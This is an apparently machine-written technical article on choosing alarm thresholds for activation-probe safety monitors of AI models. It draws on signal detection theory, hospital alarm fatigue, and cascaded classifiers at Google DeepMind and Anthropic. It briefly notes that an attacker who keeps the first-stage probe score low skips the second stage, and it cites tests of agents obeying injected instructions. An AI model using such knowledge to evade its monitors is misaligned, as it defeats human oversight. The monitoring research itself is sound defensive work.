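Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. Green and Swets (1966) is the standard reference for its use in psychology, and Landy gives a full modern derivation in *Signal Detection Theory*. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) argued for applying such methods to diagnosis.

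To use the rule, a developer must convert $\beta$ into a threshold on the probe's score. If the training data contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, and the scores are well calibrated (so that 90% of cases scoring 0.9 in such data are harmful), a score $s$ corresponds to a likelihood ratio of $s/(1-s)$. A $\beta$ of 2 then puts the threshold at about 0.67. In real traffic with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, however, a score of 0.9 means only a 0.9% probability of harm. If calibration is doubtful, it is safer to test every threshold on labelled cases, with harmful and harmless cases weighted to match real traffic, and keep the threshold with the lowest total cost.

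### A worked example

Take a monitor with a d-prime of 2, one harmful case in 1,000, and a miss that costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. Then $\beta$ is 999/500, or about 2. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmless scores average zero, the best threshold is

$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln \beta}{d'} = 1 + \frac{0.69}{2} \approx 1.35$$

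About 74% of harmful cases and 8.9% of harmless ones score above 1.35. If 100 of 100,000 cases are harmful, the monitor catches 74 of them and raises about 8,900 false alarms. That is 120 false alarms for each harmful case it catches, a precision of 0.8%.

This is still the best threshold under the stated costs. If a false alarm costs one unit, the 100 misses without a monitor would cost 50,000 units, and the monitor reduces the total to about 21,700. A stricter threshold that flagged 1% of harmless cases would avoid about 7,900 false alarms but miss 37 more harmful cases, for a total of about 32,400.

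The best threshold changes with the base rate. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers chose thresholds for screening donated blood and kept them when the tests came to be used for diagnosis. Infections ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If costs stayed constant, the best $\beta$ would range from about 3,000 to nearly 1. A developer who tunes an activation monitor on a test set that is half harmful, then deploys it where one case in 1,000 is harmful, makes an error of similar size.

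The harm from a missed case can also favor a low threshold when the base rate favors a high one. A missed crack in an aircraft wing endangers many passengers, which is a reason for a low threshold, but cracks are so rare that even a fairly strict threshold can produce too many false alarms to handle. Landy cites evidence that people are bad at finding the best compromise when harmful cases are much rarer than harmless ones. This is a good reason to calculate the threshold, even from rough estimates of how much harm each kind of error does.

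### When false alarms weaken the next response

The rule assumes that the 8,900th false alarm does as much harm as the first, and that someone responds properly to every real alarm. Both assumptions fail if reviewers respond less as false alarms accumulate, which laboratory evidence on the cry-wolf effect makes plausible.

Aviation has had this problem because cockpit systems that warn of wind shear or nearby aircraft are only moderately accurate and the dangers are rare. According to Swets and colleagues, officials have asked whether one true alarm in 20 is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. The US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered a shutdown of collision-warning devices on airliners because they distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Even so, buyers commonly specified a high true-positive rate and did not mention false positives.

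As a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers answer every alarm when at least 10% of alarms are real. Below that, the share they answer falls in proportion to precision, so at 5% precision they answer a random half. The table shows how much this can matter for the monitor in the worked example, again with 100 harmful cases in 100,000.

| Harmless cases flagged | Total alarms | Precision | Harmful cases flagged | Harmful cases reviewers catch |
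|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9% | about 8,990 | 0.8% | 74 | 6 |
| 1% | about 1,040 | 3.6% | 37 | 13 |
| 0.15% | about 170 | 10% | 17 | 17 |
| 0.01% | about 14 | 30% | 4 | 4 |

The rule's recommended threshold flags the largest number of harmful cases, but reviewers catch only 6 of them. They catch nearly three times as many when the monitor raises one-fiftieth as many alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) analyses the same problem for weather warnings. In its model, the share of people who heed a warning depends on the false-alarm rate, which changes the best warning threshold.

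Few developers will know exactly how reviewers' behaviour depends on precision, so a simple alarm budget may be more practical. It limits alarms to the number reviewers can check properly. If they can check 200 alarms a day from 100,000 cases, the developer raises the threshold until only 0.2% of cases trigger an alarm. The example monitor would then catch about 18 of the 100 harmful cases. Alarm budgets are easy to enforce because nobody has to label alarms to count them.

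The operator should also work out what cost per miss the budget implies. At 200 alarms a day, $\beta$ is about 46, which would be right if a miss cost only 22 times as much as a false alarm. A case just below this threshold has about a 1 in 23 chance of being harmful. If a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, checking that case would save, on average, about 23 times what it cost, so the operator in this example should hire more reviewers.

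A minimum precision protects reviewers' trust more directly. With base rate $\pi$, a precision of at least $p$ requires

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \ge \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a precision of 10% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the true-positive rate must be 111 times the false-positive rate. The example monitor reaches this ratio when it flags 0.15% of harmless cases. However, someone has to label alarms to estimate precision, and the estimate goes out of date whenever the base rate changes.

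A monitor that adjusts its threshold to keep alarms at 200 a day will raise it during a wave of attacks, when more of its alarms are real. It is safer to set the threshold from ordinary traffic, keep it fixed, and arrange for extra reviewers when alarms surge.

### Adding self-corrected errors

So far the harmless cases have formed a single group. In practice, some contain an error that the model corrects, and a monitor that detects errors will flag those far more often than the rest. Let $q$ be the share of harmless cases that contain a self-corrected error, $h$ the share of those that raise an alarm, and $f$ the share of all other harmless cases that do. Then

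$$\text{FPR} = q\,h + (1-q)\,f$$

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless cases that contain no errors. If 1 in 1,000 cases is harmful, a developer whose harmless test cases contained no errors would expect a precision of 7.4%. But if 5% of harmless cases contain a self-corrected error, and the monitor flags 60% of those, the false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 3.95%, and precision falls to 2.0%.

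Self-corrected errors make up only 5% of the harmless cases here but cause 76% of the false alarms. Eliminating ordinary misreadings would therefore raise precision only from 2.0% to 2.6%. Reducing $h$ from 60% to 10%, perhaps by reading a later layer or waiting for more tokens, would raise it to 5.2% if detection stayed the same.

Raising the threshold instead works only to the extent that corrected errors score lower than lasting ones. The next table compares three situations, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width. In the first, there are no self-corrected errors. In the second, corrected errors score somewhat lower than lasting ones, as in the example. In the third, both kinds of error have the same distribution of scores.

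| Error-free harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases caught | Precision, no corrected errors | Precision, corrected errors score lower | Precision, identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 35% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 29% | 74% | 4.3% | 1.95% |

With no corrected errors, a stricter threshold buys a large gain in precision. With identical scores it buys almost nothing, because each increase removes lasting and corrected errors in the same proportion. Precision can never exceed

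$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

which is 1.96% here. That is simply the share of all errors that do harm. The monitor would lose nearly two-thirds of the harmful cases it used to catch and still raise about 50 false alarms for every real one.

When the scores are identical, the likelihood ratio has a matching limit of $1/q$, or 20 in this example, however high the score. The odds that a case is harmless are 999 to 1, so an alarm is worth raising only if a miss is more than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Otherwise, the best threshold is one that no score reaches, and the developer should switch the monitor off or find a signal that distinguishes the two kinds of error.

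Corrected errors lower a monitor's precision much less when uncorrected errors are common. In Phan's tests without planted errors, about one in six of R1-8B's answers was wrong, and only about 2.3% of its right answers followed wrong reasoning. A monitor with the same 80%, 60% and 1% alarm rates would have a precision of about 86% on this data. The important quantity is the number of corrected errors per harmful case, which is about 50 in the invented example and about 0.12 in Phan's data. Corrected errors are therefore a bigger problem for a safety monitor that looks for rare events than for one that looks for common wrong answers.

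### How Google DeepMind weighted its errors

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for the Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They reasoned that a monitor should almost never flag ordinary prompts but may occasionally flag a hard negative.

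False alarms on ordinary traffic thus count ten times as heavily as misses, which may seem to put convenience ahead of security. But the weights apply to rates, not to single cases. The average cost per case is

$$(1-\pi)\,C_{FA}\times\text{FPR} + \pi\,C_M \times \text{miss rate}$$

so a weight ratio of ten is the same as a $\beta$ of 10. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, these weights would imply that a single missed attack costs about 100 times as much as a single false alarm. If one in 100,000 were, the implied figure would be about 10,000. A developer who copies the weights to a product with a different base rate will be making a different judgement about costs.

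In an earlier version of the work, misses had a weight of 1, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 50. The results for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected show the effect:

| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26% | 39% |

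They raised the weight because the lower one led to extremely high miss rates. They also tried fixed limits on the false-positive rate, similar to an alarm budget, but found the results confusing because a small change in a probe could push it over the limit and abruptly change its score.

The probe flagged hard negatives about ten times as often as ordinary prompts, so they affect a monitor in the same way as self-corrected errors. A developer can also give self-corrected errors their own weight, which should be proportional to their share of real traffic times the cost of a false alarm on them. A low weight is right for a group that is rare or whose false alarms have a low cost, but it would be a mistake if that group caused three-quarters of the false alarms.

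### Sending uncertain cases to a second monitor

With a single threshold, the monitor has to classify every case, including those where its score is not very informative. A cascade uses two thresholds. Cases that score below the lower one are treated as harmless, cases above the upper one raise an alarm, and those in between go to a second monitor that is better but more expensive to run. Swets and colleagues describe a similar process in law school admissions. An index of grades and test scores sorts applicants into presumed admissions, presumed rejections and a middle group whose applications the committee reads closely.

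Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger language model prompted to spot cyberattacks. To choose the thresholds, they started by sending every case to Flash. They then used the probe alone to classify some of the lowest-scoring cases as harmless and some of the highest-scoring as harmful. At each step, they chose the cases that added the least error per call to Flash saved.

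The best cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. A cheaper cascade, which cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case, also had a lower error than Flash alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most of these comparisons, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the lower error.

Sending more than the best share of cases to Flash made the results worse. One likely reason is that Flash is less accurate than the probe on some inputs. It wrongly flagged 14.1% of the short hard negatives, compared with 6.7% for the probe. A developer should check that the second monitor is more accurate than the first on the cases it will receive, which are the hardest ones and may include many self-corrected errors.

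### Why the first stage can be loose

In Anthropic's cascade, a high probe score sends the exchange to a separate text classifier, and the system blocks the exchange only if a weighted average of the two scores is high enough. A false alarm at the first stage only adds the compute needed to run the second, so $C_{FA}$ in the threshold rule is small and the best first-stage threshold is low. In an earlier version that used two text classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

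A loose threshold also makes a weaker first stage acceptable. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. If the probe had blocked those requests itself, it would have hindered scientists' work, but in a cascade most of them may never notice the false alarms.

During a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalated and 500 flagged, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final flag rate is 87% lower than the first-generation system's 0.38%.

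Most of that drop didn't come from the cascade. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier design, with separate classifiers for requests and replies, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. A single classifier that read both together refused 0.038%, which is less than the final cascade did. The cascade mainly reduced computation, needing about one-fortieth as much as that single classifier, and attackers found serious weaknesses in it less often.

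The 0.05% also isn't quite a false-positive rate, because the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, though Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, a fifth of its refusals would be correct. Neither account reports how many refusals were correct, so the system's precision is unknown.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

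A cascade that requires both stages to agree reduces false alarms only to the extent that the stages wrongly flag different cases. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless cases and the second, used alone, would flag 1%. If their mistakes are independent, both stages flag only 0.05% of harmless cases. If the first stage also flags every harmless case that the second would flag, the figure stays at 1%, and the cascade only saves computation. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 85% detection, precision would be 63% with independent mistakes and 8% with shared ones.

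Swets and colleagues discuss a cautionary example from medicine, in which a company screens its employees for HIV and about 0.3% of them are infected. Those who test positive take a second, more conclusive test. Even among people who test positive on both, only an estimated 13% are infected, so about six in seven would receive a false diagnosis.

Self-corrected errors are especially likely to cause false alarms at both stages, because a second stage that detects errors can correctly confirm the error even though no alarm is needed. In the earlier mixture example, the first stage flags 80 harmful cases in 100,000, along with about 3,000 corrected errors and about 950 other harmless cases. Suppose the second stage checks whether an error occurred, and confirms 90% of the harmful cases, 90% of the corrected errors and 2% of the rest. That leaves 72 real alarms and about 2,700 false ones, a precision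 of 2.6%. If the second stage instead checks the finished answer, still confirms 90% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 2% of all the harmless cases it receives, there are about 79 false alarms and precision rises to 48%.

So the two stages should examine different things. Following an activation probe with a check of the output makes sense for corrected errors, as long as the operator can hold the output until the check finishes. A second probe on the same activations would use fewer resources but would probably make the same mistakes, unless its developer trained it to predict the outcome.

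The cascade raises an alarm only when both stages flag a case, so it misses every harmful case that either stage misses. If each stage misses 10% of harmful cases, the cascade misses 19% when the misses are independent but only 10% when both stages miss the same cases. For given error rates, the cascade therefore works best when its stages miss the same harmful cases but flag different harmless ones.

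Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found something close to this with a very low first-stage threshold. Their two-stage systems, designed to detect requests for help with biological weapons, often did slightly better than the strong classifier alone. They think the weak first stage removed many more cases that the strong classifier would have wrongly flagged than cases it would have rightly flagged. The cost of such a system is

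$$\text{total cost} = \text{cost}_1 + k \times \text{cost}_2$$

where $k$ is the share of harmless cases passed on. If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the second stage and passes on 5.5%, the total is 5.6% of the cost of running the second stage on everything.

The gain may disappear when attackers target the probes. The attackers whose prompts appeared in that test had been trying to defeat other classifiers and knew nothing about the probes. Someone who learned how to keep the first stage's score low would never face the second stage, so developers should measure the first stage's misses separately, using attackers who are trying to get past it.

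### Graded alarms

A monitor can also have several thresholds that each trigger a different response. Swets and colleagues point out that diagnosis often involves graded actions. If a mammogram suggests a moderate probability of cancer, the patient might have her next mammogram earlier than usual, and a higher probability might lead to a biopsy.

The threshold rule also applies when the operator can choose between running a second check and blocking the reply. Suppose a check costs 1 unit on a harmless case and prevents 400 units of harm on a harmful one, while blocking costs 50 units on a harmless case and prevents 500 on a harmful one. The check is worthwhile when the odds of harm exceed 1/400, a probability of about 0.25%. Blocking costs 49 units more than checking and prevents 100 units more harm, so it is better when the odds exceed 0.49, a probability of about 33%. With only one threshold,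 the operator would have to block many harmless replies or let many suspicious ones through unchecked.

Grades can also help when a person responds to the alarms, by showing how much confidence each alarm deserves. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* tested this with a game in which people either risked a loss or paid to avoid it. Some received a firm recommendation and others a probability. Probabilities were better at getting people to change what they would have done without a forecast, while firm recommendations were better at getting them to stick with it. Firm warnings were less effective because they conveyed false certainty.

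This favours showing a probability instead of a bare alarm to a reviewer whose default is to let the model continue. However, the players faced a simple choice and had no queue of other alarms waiting. The probability must also be accurate on real traffic. A reviewer who sees "90%" on cases with a true 0.9% chance of harm will soon learn to ignore the number. Correcting it for the base rate is not enough if the developer has left out the self-corrected errors.

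## Testing the alarm on the unit that pays for it

To use any of these threshold calculations, a developer has to measure error rates on the unit that each response covers. If a reviewer reads a whole conversation every time the monitor raises an alarm, the work wasted on false alarms depends on how many harmless conversations set it off. Even an accurate false-alarm rate per token doesn't give that number.

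### Choosing the alarm unit

The alarm unit is whatever the monitor or operator acts on after a single alarm. If the monitor blocks single tool calls, the unit is a tool call. If it stops an agent until someone has checked everything the agent did, the unit is the whole run. The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues describe flags a response at the first step that crosses its threshold, so its unit is the response. If an agent makes several attempts at one task and an operator reviews them together, the unit is the task.

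Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits on how far the two rates can differ. If a harmless unit contains $n$ readings, each with false-positive rate $p$, the chance $R$ that the unit raises at least one alarm satisfies

$$p \le R \le \min(1, np)$$

$R$ is at its lower limit when the readings always set off the alarm together, and at its upper limit when no two ever do. With 50 readings at 1% each, $R$ could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, so the developer has to measure it.

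A hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how much this varies in practice. The Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital stays. In each of four health systems, the study used the threshold that caught 60% of the stays with sepsis. In the third column, a prediction counts as a false positive if no sepsis followed within four hours.

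| Health system | Median predictions per stay | False-positive rate per prediction | False-positive rate per stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 93 | 4% | 17% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 83 | 7% | 12% |
| Emory | 16 | 3% | 6% |
| MetroHealth | 11 | 4% | 4% |

Michigan and MetroHealth had the same false-alarm rate per prediction, but a harmless stay was about four times as likely to set off the alarm in Michigan because patients there had many more predictions per stay.

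The time limit matters as well as the unit. Precision was 13 to 26% per stay but only 2 to 4% per prediction, where sepsis had to follow within four hours. When Wong and colleagues instead counted a prediction as right if sepsis came at any time during the stay, precision per prediction rose to 13 to 26%, so most of the gap came from the four-hour limit. A developer of an activation monitor must likewise decide whether an alarm at token 50 counts as right if the harmful action comes at token 3,000, and should do so before looking at results.

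Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that choosing between per-patient and per-prediction scoring can reverse the conclusion about a monitor. In another hospital network, the same sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. For patients who developed sepsis, the per-patient figure used only the eight hours before it began, so it ignored any earlier false alarms. Staff couldn't apply that window to a live alarm because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin.

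Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do. The AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms silenced the later alarms that mattered. An operator who plans to show reviewers only the first alarm in each conversation should test the monitor with that rule on, since an alarm on a corrected error could hide a later alarm on a harmful error.

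### Four tests with thresholds fixed in advance

Gao tested activation monitors as an operator would use them. In each of four settings, Gao trained the monitors on one set of cases, chose thresholds on a second, and counted alarms on a third without changing the monitors or thresholds. The thresholds were meant to flag at most 5% or 10% of harmless units. Gao also specified beforehand what each monitor should predict, when it would read the model, what the alarm unit was, and which text-based monitor it had to beat.

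The settings were:

- **High-stakes inputs.** The monitor had to recognise inputs where a lot was at stake. The unit was one input.
- **Refusals.** The monitor had to predict, before Llama-3.2-3B wrote anything, whether it would refuse. The unit was one request.
- **AgentDojo.** In this set of simulated office tasks, an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B reads material containing a hostile instruction. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. The unit was one task with one hostile instruction, attempted ten times.
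- **ST-WebAgentBench.** Here a Qwen2.5-7B agent works in a web application for managing customers, and the monitor had to predict whether it would fail the task. The unit was a template from which several similar tasks were made.

For AgentDojo, Gao took the highest score among an unit's safe attempts and the highest among its unsafe ones:

$$Z^- = \max_{i\,\text{safe}} S_i, \qquad Z^+ = \max_{i\,\text{unsafe}} S_i$$

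Here $S_i$ is the score for attempt $i$. The false-alarm rate is the share of units whose $Z^-$ exceeds the threshold, and the detection rate is the share whose $Z^+$ exceeds it. A task with both safe and unsafe attempts counts towards both rates.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | Harmless flagged, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget | Harmless flagged, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
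| High-stakes inputs, text and activations | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, text and activations | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, activation at last token | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, text and activations | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activation at last token | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

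The first two monitors missed about a third of the cases at the 5% budget, despite AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, which many papers would call excellent. Some misses are expected even at these AUROCs. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, the monitors would catch 78% and 69% of cases at a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. The activations were still useful, since the text-based monitors alone caught 38% of the high-stakes inputs and 61% of the refusals at the same budget.

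On AgentDojo, the average-activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts tasks. The threshold also had to be very strict. Each harmless unit's score was the highest score among its safe attempts, and the threshold was the second-highest of 100 such scores. An unsafe attempt can therefore score higher than most safe ones and still fall below the threshold.

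Other AgentDojo thresholds failed in the opposite direction, flagging 18.7 to 20% of harmless units when they were meant to flag at most 10%. Gao calculated that if the calibration and test tasks had come from the same population, a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The two sets of tasks probably differed in some way that affected the monitor, even though the agent and the code were the same.

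The results also differed with the number of attempts per unit. In a later analysis with new thresholds, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe tasks at the 5% budget when each task had one attempt, and 2 of 38 when each had ten. The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retries. It does show that an operator can't apply a result for ten attempts to an agent that gets only one.

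A monitor can become more useful even as its AUROC falls. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to perform well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC dropped from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% budget caught only 57% of refusals, compared with 72% for the original, so the method doesn't reliably improve the monitor.

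None of the monitors met Gao's full standard for a working alarm, which included catching at least 80% of cases. Gao chose that bar, and another operator might accept 72%. The agent results are also limited. AgentDojo had 38 unsafe tasks, below the minimum of 40 set in advance, and both agent tests used activations from one layer of the same 7-billion-parameter model. Gao had seen earlier results on the first two settings before this analysis, and didn't measure the cost of reviews or blocked actions. The study gives strong reasons to test alarms at a fixed threshold, but can't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

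### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Gao's last setting produced no alarms because it had too few harmless cases to set a threshold. The minimum follows from a short argument. Suppose a developer scores $m$ harmless units and puts the threshold at the highest score. This threshold is too low if more than a share $\alpha$ of all harmless units would exceed it. That can happen only if all $m$ sampled units came from the lowest-scoring $1-\alpha$ of the population, which has a probability of at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep the risk of a bad threshold at or below $\delta$, the developer needs

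$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05.

| False-alarm budget | Harmless units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

ST-WebAgentBench had 23 harmless units for calibration, too few even for the 10% budget. So Gao set the threshold at infinity and didn't count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

A calibration set only slightly larger than the minimum is also a problem, because it makes the threshold stricter than the budget requires, so the monitor misses cases it could have caught. With the 69 harmless inputs in the high-stakes test, a 5% budget puts the threshold at the highest score, which on average would flag only 1 in 70 harmless inputs, or 1.4%. With the 372 in the refusal test, the threshold can drop to the twelfth-highest score, which would flag about 3.2%. More data wouldn't have helped the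 refusal monitor much, however, because with a looser threshold that carried no guarantee, the activation monitor caught 75% of refusals at the 5% budget instead of 72%.

The units must also be independent and come from the traffic the monitor will run on. If the alarm unit is a conversation, three thousand tokens from ten conversations count as ten units. AgentDojo met the size requirement with 100 units, but its 10% thresholds still failed because the test tasks differed from the ones used to set them.

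For small budgets, the easiest source of harmless cases is ordinary traffic, but some of it may be harmful. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 2,995 contains about three. The highest score in the sample could then come from an attack, and a monitor with its threshold set there would miss every attack that scores lower. Reading the few dozen highest-scoring cases by hand before setting the threshold would catch most such mistakes.

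The guarantee applies to harmless units as a whole, not to each group within them. If 5% of harmless tasks contain a self-corrected error, a monitor could flag all of those tasks and still stay within a 5% limit on false alarms.

### Alarms that come from a few sources

A small share of patients can account for most of a hospital's alarms, which an average rate doesn't show. In the intensive care recordings that Lansdowne and colleagues used to simulate oximeter alarms, 10% of patients accounted for 57.4% of the overall alarm rate with an oxygen limit of 90% and a 15-second delay. With a limit of 84% and a 45-second delay, the top tenth accounted for 81.6%. Their share rose even though their median rate fell from 4.6 alarms an hour to 0.5, because other patients' alarms fell by a larger proportion.

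Most patients had frequent alarms only some of the time. At the tighter setting, 61% of three-hour periods had no alarms. Of the patients who had more than about one alarm an hour in at least one period, nearly half exceeded that rate in less than a fifth of their periods. If a nurse loosened the limits for a patient with frequent alarms and didn't reset them, they would often stay loose through long quiet spells.

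Some of the concentration is predictable. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate in intensive care* analyses 3,205 patients in Berlin. Those whose blood pressure was measured through a line in an artery had 4.7 times the odds of a high alarm rate, after adjustment for other characteristics. This may be because the extra sensor is another source of alarms.

In Gao's AgentDojo test at the 5% budget, the activation monitor raised no false alarms and the text-based monitor raised two, both on tasks set in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The text-based monitor's false-positive rate was 14.3% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall. Two alarms are far too few to establish a pattern, but an operator whose agents work mainly in Slack would be unwise to plan for a rate of 2.7%.

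The developer of an activation monitor can check whether a few sources cause most of the alarms by counting them separately for each user, tool, task type and prompt template. A mean far above the median is a quick sign that they do. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, newborns in a Kenyan unit had a mean of 371 pulse-rate alarms each but a median of 199. If one prompt template causes most of the false alarms, fixing the monitor on that template will usually reduce detection less than raising the threshold for everyone.

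When a few users trigger most of the alarms, the results are also less certain than if the same number of alarms came from many users. A hundred alarms from one user who keeps asking similar questions provide little more evidence than a single alarm. Gao estimated uncertainty by resampling whole requests or tasks, which keeps related readings together, and a developer can resample whole users in the same way.

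### A test with three groups

A false-positive rate also combines misreadings with alarms on corrected errors. To separate them, a developer can sort test cases into three groups and report the alarm rate on each:

- **Clean:** the model made no error and its output was right.
- **Corrected:** the model made an error but its output was right.
- **Failed:** the model made an error and its output was wrong or harmful.

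Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of failed cases and flag 4% of harmless ones. Of the harmless cases, 5% contain a corrected error and the rest are clean. The first monitor flags 1% of clean cases and 61% of corrected ones, while the second flags 4% of each. About three-quarters of the first monitor's false alarms are therefore on corrected errors, while most of the second's are on clean cases.

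The first step is to run the model with the monitor recording its scores but not intervening, so that the model has a chance to correct itself. Someone then has to find the errors without using the probe's scores, because errors the probe missed would otherwise end up in the clean group. In mathematics or programming, a checker can test each written step. Cases with a harmless error that the model never corrected, such as a mistake in an abandoned line of reasoning, should form a separate group.

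The groups should also be alike in difficulty, length and topic. The closest existing design is the matched set of clean and corrupted arithmetic problems that Goel and colleagues used. A better version would leave out problems the model can't solve even without a planted error.

The model's own errors are better test material than planted ones, but cases where the model corrects them can be scarce. In Phan and colleagues' tests without planted errors, R1-8B reached a wrong conclusion and then gave the right answer in 1.9% of runs. At that rate, collecting 60 corrected cases would take about 3,200 runs. If the monitor flagged 18 of the 60, the true alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 43%. The developer can add cases with planted errors to enlarge the sample, provided it reports them separately.

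The failed group also needs to be chosen carefully. Subhnil and colleagues called a point in a wrong solution unrecoverable if at most 10% of continuations from that point, and from each later point they checked, reached the right answer. More than half of the wrong solutions were already unrecoverable before the model had written anything. If a developer puts every wrong answer in the failed group, the test will mostly measure whether the monitor recognises problems that are too hard for the model.

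A simple rule based on length is a useful check on the matching. Subhnil and colleagues found that none of the individual probes they tested located the step that ruined a solution more accurately than guessing from the solution's length. If a length rule separates corrected cases from failed ones as well as the monitor does, either the groups are badly matched or the probe adds little.

For corrections across layers, the developer can use paired prompts like Deng's and create failures by damaging only the late layers. The damaged model will then give wrong answers to some prompts that the intact model answers correctly after a wrong-dip. Both versions have the same activations before the damaged layers, so a probe in the middle layers must give them the same score. Only a rule that also uses later layers could distinguish the corrected case from the failed one. Because the failures are artificial,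 this tests the layer rule but can't estimate how often it will be needed.

### Sorting live alarms

Test cases never match real traffic exactly, so the developer should also sort a sample of live alarms by whether the error reached the output. Hospitals have reviewed their own alarms on a large scale. Nurse scientists working for Drew and colleagues checked heart-rhythm alarms using a written protocol and reached 95% agreement.

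Reviewers could give each of an activation monitor's alarms one of four labels: the monitor misread the model, the model corrected the error, the error reached the output, or the outcome is unclear. They should not see the probe's score, which could influence their judgement. Two people should label some of the same alarms so that the developer can measure how well they agree.

If the monitor stops the model, the operator doesn't know whether the model would have corrected the error. To estimate this, the operator can copy the case into a test environment with simulated tools and let the model continue several times. If the model corrects the error in seven of ten continuations, the alarm counts as 0.7 of an alarm on a corrected error. For outputs that can do little harm, the operator could instead let a random few per cent of flagged cases continue as normal.

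Sorting alarms measures precision but can't reveal missed cases, because those raised no alarm. Reviewers also need a sample of cases that didn't trigger an alarm, with extra cases from just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common.

### Results that call for a change

A high alarm rate on clean cases points to misreadings, and the fix is a better probe or a higher threshold. If the rate is low on clean cases but high on corrected ones, the right change depends on when the score falls.

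| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Scores on corrected errors fall in later layers, before the model writes the token | The layer rule: give later layers more weight |
| Scores on corrected errors fall within a few tokens, while those on failed cases stay high | The delay: wait slightly longer |
| Scores are equally high and last equally long on corrected and failed cases | The target: train the probe on outcomes, or check the output |
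| The monitor misses failed cases whose scores were high only briefly | The delay: shorten it |
| The monitor misses failed cases with high scores in middle layers and low scores in late ones | The layer rule: stop requiring confirmation from a late layer |

Changing the target takes the most work, because it requires new labels and a new probe. It is worth considering when the monitor flags failed and corrected cases at similar rates. If it flags 80% of failed cases and 75% of corrected ones, for example, an alarm barely helps predict which errors will survive. Before replacing the monitor, the developer should train a trial probe on outcomes and test whether it separates the two groups on problems left out of its training. If it doesn't, effort is better spent checking the finished output.

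A developer who adjusts the delay until the test results look good has fitted it to the test cases, so the final figures should come from other cases, set aside until every setting is fixed.

### When to repeat the test

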